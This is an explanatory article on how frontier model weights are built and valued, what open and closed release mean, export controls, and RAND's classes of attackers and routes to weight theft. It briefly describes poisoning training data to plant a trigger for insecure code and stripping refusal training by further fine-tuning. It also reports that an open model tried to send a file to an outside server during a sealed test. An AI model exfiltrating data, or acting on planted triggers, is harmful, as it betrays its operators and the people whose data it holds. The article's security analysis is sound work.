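# How governments brief frontier AI developers on threats to model weights, and how closed models are protected

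## What are model weights, and what do open and closed release mean?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A trained model consists of its weights and a much shorter program that uses them, so anyone with both and enough computing power can run it. Some frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) publish their weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. Others keep the weights on their own or their partners' computers and let customers use the model only through a service, which is a closed release. Closed weights are valuable, and foreign intelligence services may try to steal them. Governments usually know more about those services than companies do.

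Governments therefore give companies threat briefings, which tell them who may attack them, how, and what to do about it. These range from classified conversations with a few executives to public notices. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes a public notice in which the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned that China-based companies train their own models on the outputs of American ones.

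### How training makes the weights and how a model runs

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of what a layer does is multiplication and addition. It takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds another list b (the biases) and applies some fixed, simple function f:

y = f(Wx + b)

The result y goes to the next layer. Strictly, only the entries of W are weights, but *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, counts the biases too. Two of its authors told SecurityWeek that the phrase is "a casual term for all the trainable parameters". From here on, "parameter" and "weight" mean the same thing.

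The tables are large. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 93 layers and a width of 7,168, meaning each list passed between layers is 7,168 numbers long. One square table of that width holds about 51 million weights, and the whole model has 2.8 trillion.

A training program sets these numbers, starting from random values. It shows the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one; four tokens make about three words). It compares the prediction with the token that really follows, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with more text until it has covered a large part of what people have put on the internet. Later rounds of training use the same kind of small adjustment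 to turn the text predictor into an assistant and to make it refuse dangerous requests, so the refusals also depend on the weights.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ calculations. If every person on Earth did one calculation per second, this would take about 400 million years. Developers use hundreds of thousands of specialized chips (GPUs) to finish in a reasonable time.

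Running the finished model costs far less than training it, and the weights stay fixed. The user's text goes in as tokens, passes through the layers, and comes out as a score for every token in the vocabulary, of which K3 has about 160,000. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. K3 reduces the computation by splitting most of its weights into 896 groups, or "experts", and sending each token to only 16 of them, so each token uses 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total. The operator still has to hold practically all the weights in fast memory, because the next token may need different experts, and a laptop doesn't have enough. Dell's listing of K3 gives a server with Nvidia B300 chips as the compatible machine. Such a server is expensive, but a mid-sized company or a government agency could readily buy one.

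According to RAND, someone who stole a model's weights would still need computing power to run them and the model's architecture, which is the plan of its layers and connections. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

### The size of the file and the cost of making it

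The size of a weight file is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. Moonshot AI gives K3's weights in a 4-bit format, and a byte is eight bits, so each parameter takes half a byte:

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The real file is somewhat larger because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of numbers, and developers often keep a few sensitive parts at higher precision. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision for uncompressed models, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes. Either version fits on one commercial hard drive.

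It is harder to say how far this applies to closed models, because their sizes are often secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts for several of their largest systems. In 2024, RAND assumed that frontier models reach terabytes and would grow. Even if a closed model were ten times the size of K3, its weights at half a byte each would fit in a small box of drives. The size helps the defender a little, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than one of a few pages. How long the copying takes depends on limits that the owner can set.

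Producing the file, however, is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million and took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, or about 28,000 years on a single chip. These outside estimates rest partly on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from its previous model. Two years earlier, RAND quoted lower costs of a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

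Someone who steals a model's weights saves more than the cost of its final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Budgets have grown substantially since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023, though that total presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

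### The range of release

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. The table shows what a user can do at each of four steps along it. An API (second column) is the programming interface that a customer's software uses to send requests to a hosted model and get its answers.

| | Downloadable weights | Public API | Vetted customers only | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | Anyone with the hardware | Almost anyone with an account | Customers whom the developer approves | The developer's staff |
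| Can the user read the weights? | Yes | No | No | Only staff with access rights |
| Can the user change the model? | Yes, in any way | Only through a tuning service, if the developer offers one | As with a public API | Yes, with access rights |
| Can the user remove its safeguards? | Yes | No, though users can try to trick the model | No, though the developer may lift some | Yes, with access rights |
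| Can the developer watch the use and stop it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI counted, 45 were released through an API, the most common kind of release, followed by unrestricted open weights. The dataset is hand-picked, so these figures show a tendency, not a complete count. The "unreleased" category also combines models that only the developer can use with models that select partners can use as well, which are separate steps above.

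K3 was at two of these steps within a couple of weeks. The Wire China (2026) dates the release of the "open-weight model" to July 16, but on that day the public could reach it only through Moonshot's own apps and API. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, promised the full weights by July 27. Once they were out, people could study the stored numbers themselves, which API customers cannot do because they see only what the service returns. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), for example, analyzes the numbers behind *Attention Residuals*, the part of K3's design that lets a layer draw on the results of much earlier layers. The paper reports 187 places in the file where the model keeps a learned query for this purpose, and studies all but one, which the official code never uses.

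Anyone who has the weights can also avoid or remove a model's safeguards. A hosted model usually has filters that check requests and answers, and staff who can close an abusive account. These protections aren't in the weight file, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy. The file does include the model's trained habit of refusing, but more training can remove it. The new owner trains the model further on examples in which it complies, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. RAND therefore calls abuse of a model "without restrictions or monitoring" eminently feasible for anyone who has the weights. Open-weight licenses may forbid some uses, but they can't technically prevent them.

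A developer also cannot take back model weights once it has published them. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) mentions that the US government had abruptly withdrawn Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns a month before K3 appeared. Withdrawal was possible because those models ran as a service. K3 cannot be withdrawn in the same way because its weights are public. For the same reason, RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once the public has it.

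In the table, vetted access means that approved customers get a service, not the weights file. If they get the file, the developer depends on every one of them to keep it safe. Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and a copy was soon circulating online. RAND cites press coverage of that case to support its statement that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, have leaked irreversibly.

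A developer can make an open-weight release without disclosing how the model was trained. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code, and only 4 had open-source code.

### What else a developer has to protect

That "how" is one of several assets besides the weights of the current product:

- training methods, meaning the techniques and design know-how behind a model, including its architecture and the source code
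- training data, especially data that the company bought or made for itself
- customer data, such as the prompts and documents that people send to a hosted model
- unreleased models, including half-trained versions and versions that have not yet had their safety training

Whether methods are worth as much as weights depends on how much they save the next developer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the 2024 one, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years ahead in methods needs about an eighth of the computing power for the same result.

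Denain and Wu make a similar point using data on spending. If most research compute goes to finding out what works, a rival who already knows can skip much of it. They looked for signs of this in the accounts of two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which should then put a larger share of their compute into final training runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. Z.ai's was 12.3%, which was not clearly different from OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured well how large the effect is.

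Whether weights or methods are more valuable to steal also depends on the thief. Stolen weights work immediately but become outdated as newer models come out. Stolen methods improve every model the thief trains afterward, but they are of little use to someone without the chips and data to train at scale. A criminal group would presumably prefer the weights, while a state with a large AI industry might well prefer the methods.

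Methods are harder to guard than weights. A company can isolate the servers that hold its weights, and most people who work with the weights don't need to copy them. A method may be short enough to state in one sentence, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe methods leaking through conversations, conference talks and screens that other people can see. RAND started with weights in 2024 because they were valuable and protecting them looked feasible. A thief who studies stolen weights can also work out some of the methods used to create them.

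### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists group the harm an attacker can do under three properties of the thing they are protecting. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read it. A model loses confidentiality when an intruder copies its weights, even if the original keeps working as before. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission. An attacker who slipped malicious examples into the training data, so that the model wrote insecure code whenever a certain phrase came up, would break its integrity without taking anything. Availability means that authorized people can use it when they need to. Knocking an API offline with a flood of junk traffic is an attack on availability.

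Publishing a model's weights gives up their confidentiality, but their integrity and availability still matter. For example, a hospital that downloads an open model still wants to know that nobody has tampered with the file.

A closed model's weights would be safest on a machine with no network connection. But RAND points out that customers expect to reach these models online at any hour, which limits how far a developer can isolate the computers that hold the weights.

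## Why does a move from open to closed release change the security problem?

Meta and Alibaba, two of the best-known publishers of open weights, each launched a flagship model in 2026 without releasing its weights. Meta was known in AI for its open Llama models, but in April it replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark, a closed model. The Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, and API access costs developers $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

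Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships, which were open. But Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models, presents Qwen3.8 as the first "Max-class" model whose weights it released. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8 on August 3 and promised the weights for the following week, and they came out on August 12. Qwen's model card lists vision input among the features that only the hosted version had. With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba has returned to its earlier practice of selling access to its largest model and giving away smaller ones. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* reports that smaller Qwen4 models will follow with open weights.

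Other releases went the opposite way. OpenAI, which had kept its main models closed for years, published the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, four months after Muse Spark, and the French company Mistral plans to release more open-weight models. Companies seem to decide whether to publish weights model by model, and several now keep their strongest model closed and publish a weaker one.

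### Why developers close a model

One reason is revenue, since anyone with the hardware can host an open model and sell access to it in competition with the developer. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes Chinese companies as having given up revenue in exchange for worldwide adoption and trust. That was a reasonable trade for a company short of chips. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese startups struggle to serve users and train their next model at the same time. If they publish the weights, users can run the model on their own hardware. Alibaba has a large cloud business and can serve many customers itself, so it presumably gains less from publishing weights.

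Open-weight models can also be misused. The Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson write that hackers like these models because they can run them locally and change their settings. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Tencent and Moonshot have responded by making their recent models less capable of cyberattacks. Alibaba did the same with Qwen4-Max by removing training data meant to improve attacks, while keeping data on finding and fixing software flaws.

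Alibaba's method, unlike a filter on a hosted service, also limits what a thief can do with a stolen copy, because an ability that the model never learned is missing from every copy. This protection is only partial. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such data is "not perfect", and a thief could train some of the missing skills back in.

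### China's draft export controls

Chinese developers also have to consider their own government's export controls. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. The July 2025 revision (CSET, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025) added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed 40 more additions, 23 of them in AI.

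Some of these would be outright bans. Ding and Anderson report a planned ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The Ministry of Commerce explained in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that it is worried about technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code on its own, and about what "non-state actors or malicious entities" could do with it. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports two more planned bans, on the core technology of models trained with sensitive national data and on AI agents built for settings such as national defense.

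The weights of other leading models would need a license. ChinaTalk gives three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- at least 10²⁶ calculations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on public rankings of performance, usage, safety or several other measures

According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by October 20 had reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the size threshold, and Qwen4-Max would too. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower size test that applies only if the developer also trained the model on "important data", so it is uncertain which models the final rule will cover.

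The draft does not cover weights that are already public. The ministry also promises automatic licenses for open-source development, which would let a company go ahead with an export once it has registered it. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that access through an API or a website would need no license, but The Straits Times notes that installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. The easiest course for a Chinese company would therefore be to keep the weights in China and sell access to the model abroad through an API or a website.

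ChinaTalk observes that the exemption for public weights also gives companies a reason to publish quickly, before the rule is final. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the day after the comment period ended but didn't release the weights. It may have had the draft in mind, but the promise of automatic licenses suggests that the draft alone didn't force Alibaba to withhold them.

Analysts disagree on how far Beijing intends to go. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long embrace of open weights (listed in CNAS 2026). The ministry had already discussed curbs on overseas access with Alibaba and others by July. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is only making clear that it could stop open releases. Webster, writing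 two months before the draft, thought the government had not decided how to balance openness and control. An offer of automatic licenses fits Webster's view best, since it would let officials record each release and refuse later ones.

### What the developer now has to defend

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them, but three risks remain. Someone may upload an altered copy under the same or a similar name, perhaps one trained to write insecure code. People may misuse the genuine model. And the developer cannot recall the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

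Altered copies are the easiest of these to deal with. The developer publishes a hash, a short string calculated from the whole file, which changes if even one weight changes. A user who downloads the model recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one. This works only if the user gets the published hash from a source the attacker doesn't control. A match shows that the file is the developer's, but the file could still be unsafe.

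A developer that keeps its weights closed has to protect them for much longer than one that releases them. Alibaba had to protect the Qwen3.8 weights only from when the model was finished until nine days after its launch. A spy who stole them in July would have had something that everyone could download in mid-August. The Qwen4-Max weights will be worth stealing for as long as the model is better than what people can get for free.

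After the move, the developer also has to protect the weights in more places. Users of an open model run it on their own machines, while a closed developer has to serve everyone itself or through partners. Each group of servers that answers requests holds a full copy of the weights and has to accept outside traffic, so more customers usually means more copies to protect. A closed developer also has to worry about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the closed model's answers without accessing the weights.

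Theft of model weights, like publication, can't be reversed. A company can change a stolen password so that it stops working, but it can't disable stolen weights. Even if the developer trains a better model, the thief still has the old one, and the developer may never find out about the theft. In one respect theft is worse than publication. A company that publishes a model picks the date, can test the model first, and gives it to defenders and attackers at the same time, whereas after a theft only the thief has the model without restrictions.

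According to CNAS (2024), closed developers spend heavily on preventing theft because nobody can monitor how people use a model on their own hardware. A developer that has just closed its flagship model takes on the same costs but may not have the same defenses.

### What carries over from open release

A developer's older open models stay public after it moves to closed release. If Alibaba deleted Qwen3.8 from the download sites, it would make little difference, because other people have copies and have built on them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives several examples of models built on Chinese open models. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched as Japan's largest model, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, which people discovered by reading its configuration files. Singapore's Sea-Lion builds on Qwen.

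Older and smaller releases can also help a thief, who needs the architecture as well as the weights. Mint reports that Qwen4-Max uses a new Qwen4 architecture, and Alibaba plans to publish smaller models in the same series. If these share most of the design, as is likely, the public code for running them will give a thief much of what they need to run Qwen4-Max. To avoid this, Alibaba would have to give up either the smaller releases or the shared design.

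A company that used to share its models also has habits and systems built for sharing. A team that expects to publish a model in a few weeks has little reason to stop a researcher from copying it to another machine. It may send early copies to the makers of the software that runs such models, so that everything works on launch day. Qwen's page names at least four such software projects, along with two sites that host the downloads. These practices are reasonable if the file is going to be public anyway. Once the file has to stay secret, the company must find the copies, remove access that people no longer need, and make sure the account that uploads small models can't reach the large one.

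Some of that access is hard to take away because researchers need to run experiments on the model, and a rule that slows every experiment slows the company's progress. Alibaba will also have the same teams producing both public and secret files. Someone could upload the wrong file by mistake, which would have the same result as a theft.

### How the law treats published and unpublished weights

Trade-secret law protects information only while it stays secret. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over the theft of information if the company has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and the information has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. Closed weights should easily meet the economic-value condition. Published weights meet neither condition, which leaves the developer with only whatever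 protection its license and copyright law provide.

The first condition makes a company's legal protection depend on its security. A company that let hundreds of employees copy its weights freely might have trouble convincing a court that it took reasonable measures to protect them, so loose habits left over from open release could lead to both a theft and a lost lawsuit. Even if the company wins, a court can award damages or order someone to stop using the weights, but it can't make a foreign intelligence service delete them.

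US export law makes a similar distinction. It generally doesn't apply to technology and software that a company has published, but sending unpublished technology abroad may require a license. On January 13, 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that applied this distinction to AI models. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, the rule controlled certain closed weights along with advanced chips, and excluded any model whose weights were public. The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations in training, the same figure that China's draft now uses. The developer of a closed model above the threshold would have needed permission to send its weights to many foreign data centers, but could have avoided the rule by publishing them. The US government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

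The government can still act without a rule of that kind. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive to Anthropic about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license to export them to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. The department later lifted the restrictions. It is unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export, because the weights never leave the server. China's draft, unlike the directive, leaves API access unrestricted.

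Neither country's controls can do much to restrict a file that is already public. A developer that closes its models therefore gains legal and security protections that publication would have ended, and takes on new legal and security duties.

### How much of a lead would a thief gain?

The value of stolen weights depends partly on what the thief could have downloaded for nothing. Suppose that open models trail the best closed ones by a steady four months. A thief who takes a closed model's weights on the day of its release then has about four months before an equally good model is available to everyone. A thief who takes them three months after release has about one month. In general, if the lag is L months and the theft happens t months after release, the lead is

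lead = L − t

and it is zero once t is larger than L.

The table also includes the case where the best open developers stop publishing and the lag grows to eight months. Finished weights exist for some time before the public hears of them, so they can be stolen before release, in which case t is negative.

| When the theft happens | Lead if open models trail by 4 months | Lead if they trail by 8 months |
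|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 6 months | 10 months |
| On release day | 4 months | 8 months |
| Three months after release | 1 month | 5 months |
| Five months after release | None | 3 months |

Doubling the lag doubles the value of a theft on release day and multiplies the value of a theft three months later by five. So as more developers close their models, each has to guard its older models for longer. If every leading developer stopped publishing models, no new downloadable model would catch up with a stolen one. The stolen model would keep its lead until the thief could build or buy something as good.

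The calculation assumes that the thief has the computers to run the model right away, that copying it takes no time, and that one number can describe the lag. The last assumption is the weakest. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese releases have narrowed the gap a great deal since then, and that in the summer of 2026 Zhipu AI's open GLM-5.2 ranked among the world's top three models on leading benchmarks. But the gap in hacking ability may be wider than the general gap. Webster cites a joint US and UK government analysis that found recent top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities. If open developers keep removing attack skills from their models, this gap could grow while the others shrink.

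Withers (2024) suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might increase the lag. So far, the Chinese releases have tended to shorten it.

Even a correct estimate of the lag in months can understate what a thief gains. A spy agency could use four months with a strong hacking model to find flaws in widely used software, and many of those flaws would still be exploitable after others had caught up. It could also study the weights to improve its own models. A thief who keeps access to the company's network can steal each new model as it appears and so stay ahead.

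The formula overstates the gain for some thieves. A state whose own companies build strong closed models would compare the stolen weights with those models, not with the open models it can download. If its companies are only two months behind, stealing the weights on release day gains it two months.

### Is open release safer?

Supporters of open weights often argue from the history of open-source software. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) points out that community-built software now supports most of the internet and important US military systems. Anyone can look for flaws in such software and fix them. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports the claim that openness in AI likewise lets many outsiders help find security problems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues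 that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones.

In October 2026 the AI company Cohere said that an Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test on a sealed-off system. Because the model was open, Cohere could run it on its own machines, watch what it did and warn others without asking Alibaba for permission. A customer of a hosted model sends its files to the developer's servers in normal use and has to trust the developer with them.

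Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* replies that the comparison with software fails, because users can strip the safeguards from an open model with minimal effort and nobody can recall it afterward. The operator of a flawed web server has every reason to install a fix, because the flaw puts the operator's own machine at risk, but an attacker running a model that helps with hacking will not install a fix that makes it less useful. Open models are also harder to inspect than open-source software. A programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its trillions of numbers, so outsiders mostly learn about it by running tests.

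The two sides are partly talking about different people's security. Open weights are an advantage for a hospital or a bank that wants to know what its own software does, but not for people who might be targeted with someone else's model, at least once the model is good enough to do serious harm.

Closing a model may not keep its abilities out of attackers' hands. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organizations, so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that this failed within weeks, because the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results with older open-weight models. Those results prove less if the models had help, since it is much easier to confirm a flaw when someone has pointed to the right piece of code than to find it in an entire browser. But if R Street is right, some of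 Mythos's abilities were already available from open models, and stealing it would have gained a hacker less than the example above implies.

Anthropic (2026), in its position on open-weight models, suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's military. Release policy makes no difference for such a model. A military could reach nearly the same position without training a model by stealing a closed American one. It would then have a powerful system that the public can't examine and the developer can't monitor or switch off. Restricting a model to trusted defenders therefore gives them a head start only if the weights aren't stolen.

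## Who tries to steal model weights, and how?

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of an AI model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI risks by an international group of experts. The weights of two models leaked in 2023 and 2024 after their developers had given copies to outsiders. In the other known cases, hackers and employees took or tried to take other things, such as chip designs and private conversations.

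Past thefts of weights offer little to learn from, so defenders have to reason from attacks on other targets. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* does this by sorting attackers into five classes, listing 38 routes to the weights, and estimating how likely each class is to succeed with each route.

### The five attacker classes

Each class describes a single operation rather than a country or gang, because an intelligence service may spend very little on one target and a lot on another. RAND abbreviates the classes as OC, for "operational capacity". In the table's last column, "infrastructure" means the servers, tools and hijacked machines an attacker already has when the operation starts.

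| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or the insider's own access |
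| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades, plus the state powers of OC4 |

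Every class has all the abilities of the classes below it. OC3 includes both disgruntled researchers and ten-person crime gangs, which have little in common. RAND puts them together because a robust defense against either costs about the same, but the defenses only partly overlap. A company keeps a gang out by closing gaps in its network, which does little to stop an insider who already has access.

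RAND estimates that the strongest states can run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year. The little public data available fits this estimate. According to press reports that RAND cites, US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, though some were presumably smaller. Even the most capable states manage only a handful of OC5 operations. But there are also only a few frontier developers, so a state that wanted a model badly enough could use one of those operations to steal it. It is not publicly known whether any state has chosen to do so.

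### The 38 routes

To build its list, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. It also went through academic papers, official documents and commercial security reports. A route could get onto the list in any of three ways:

- RAND found a real attack that had used it.
- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely.
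- Several experts said that real cases existed but were secret.

Several of the AI-specific routes came in the second way, and a few that only some states use came in the third.

The next table groups the routes into RAND's nine categories. Each of the last three columns shows the score of the easiest route in the category for one class of attacker. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points.

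| Category | Routes | What it covers | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 4 | Running the attacker's code on the company's machines | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Using passwords or keys that belong to a real user | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Broken access control | 4 | Defeating the encryption or login system itself | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ways around the main defenses | 3 | Finding badly configured systems or less protected copies | 2 | 3 | 5 |
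| AI-specific routes | 5 | Attacking the software that runs models, or copying a model through its answers | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from hardware, networks with no outside connection | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from planting a device to an armed break-in | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Suppliers | 3 | Going through the equipment, code or vendors that the company relies on | 1 | 4 | 5 |
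| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, blackmailing or placing people | 1 | 4 | 5 |

RAND says that attackers have used the "vast majority" of these routes in the real world, and its examples include some well-defended targets. In one, Lapsus$, a loose group with teenage members, used stolen credentials to get into Microsoft, Nvidia and other large companies. In another, attackers reached the American retailer Target through a supplier, by breaking into a heating and air-conditioning contractor and using its access. In the SolarWinds breach, intruders defeated access controls by forging the digital tokens that Microsoft's cloud uses to recognize its users.

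A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. Since 2014, Google's researchers have recorded an average of 30 a year that attackers were already using, not counting any that went undetected. Zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's whole budget, while an OC4 operation could afford several. States can also get them in other ways. Chinese law, for example, requires people who find such flaws to report them to the government before telling the software's maker.

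None of these precedents involved the theft of model weights, and most of the victims weren't AI companies. The precedents are good evidence that these routes work against large organizations with money to spend on security, but weaker evidence of how often the routes would work against a developer that takes special care to protect one file.

### What the scores mean

It would be easy to misread the scores as the chance of stealing a model. Each one is the chance that a single operation succeeds with one useful step toward the weights, against an average technology company with only basic security. A complete theft usually takes several steps. Suppose that it takes three, that each has a 70 percent chance (the middle of a score of 4), and that they are independent. The chance that one attempt gets all the way is then

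0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

If the attacker makes five separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.34)⁵ ≈ 0.87

Real attempts aren't independent, since a failed one may alert the company or teach the attacker something. Still, the example shows why an attacker who can keep trying is much more dangerous than one who can try only once.

The gap between the classes is large. OC5 attackers score 5 on 20 of the 38 routes, while amateurs score 5 on none. In RAND's table, nine routes (eight according to RAND's text) score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one of the two state classes. These include getting a spy hired and defeating the physical protection built into hardware.

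The experts mostly agreed about hacking in the narrow sense and about the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about states, and about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, so their estimates are least reliable for the most dangerous attackers. RAND thinks the estimates may be too low for states, partly because many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, but one would expect competent spies to keep their attacks secret.

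The experts did generally agree that insiders are a significant risk, and the public record on AI companies so far supports this.

### The two leaks of weights

Both known leaks began with a copy that the developer had handed out. Meta had sent the LLaMA weights to approved researchers, so whoever passed them on did not need to break into the company.

The second case involved Mistral. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared online and did surprisingly well in tests. The press coverage that RAND cites put its performance close to that of GPT-4, then the leading model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. This is presumably the second, arguable case in RAND's count of leaked models.

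Whether these cases count as thefts depends partly on how theft is defined, and the *International AI Safety Report* evidently doesn't count them. They still matter to a closed developer, because any customer or partner that hosts the weights could leak them, as happened with Mistral's customer.

### Cases that did not involve weights

In July 2024 The New York Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but a company on its own is badly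 placed to judge whether a hacker has such ties.

Linwei Ding's case is the best documented because it went to trial. Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files from the company's network to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described the chips in Google's AI supercomputers, the software that makes thousands of those chips work together, and a custom networking component. During that time he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and he later founded another. While he was in China pitching the company he founded, an intern used his badge at Google's office to make it look as if Ding was at work.

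Accounts differ on how much Ding took. The US Justice Department put the number at more than 500 files when it first brought charges in 2024, and at more than 1,000 in a revised indictment a year later. At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence on more than 2,000 pages. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the revised indictment was wider and the trial figure counts pages instead of files.

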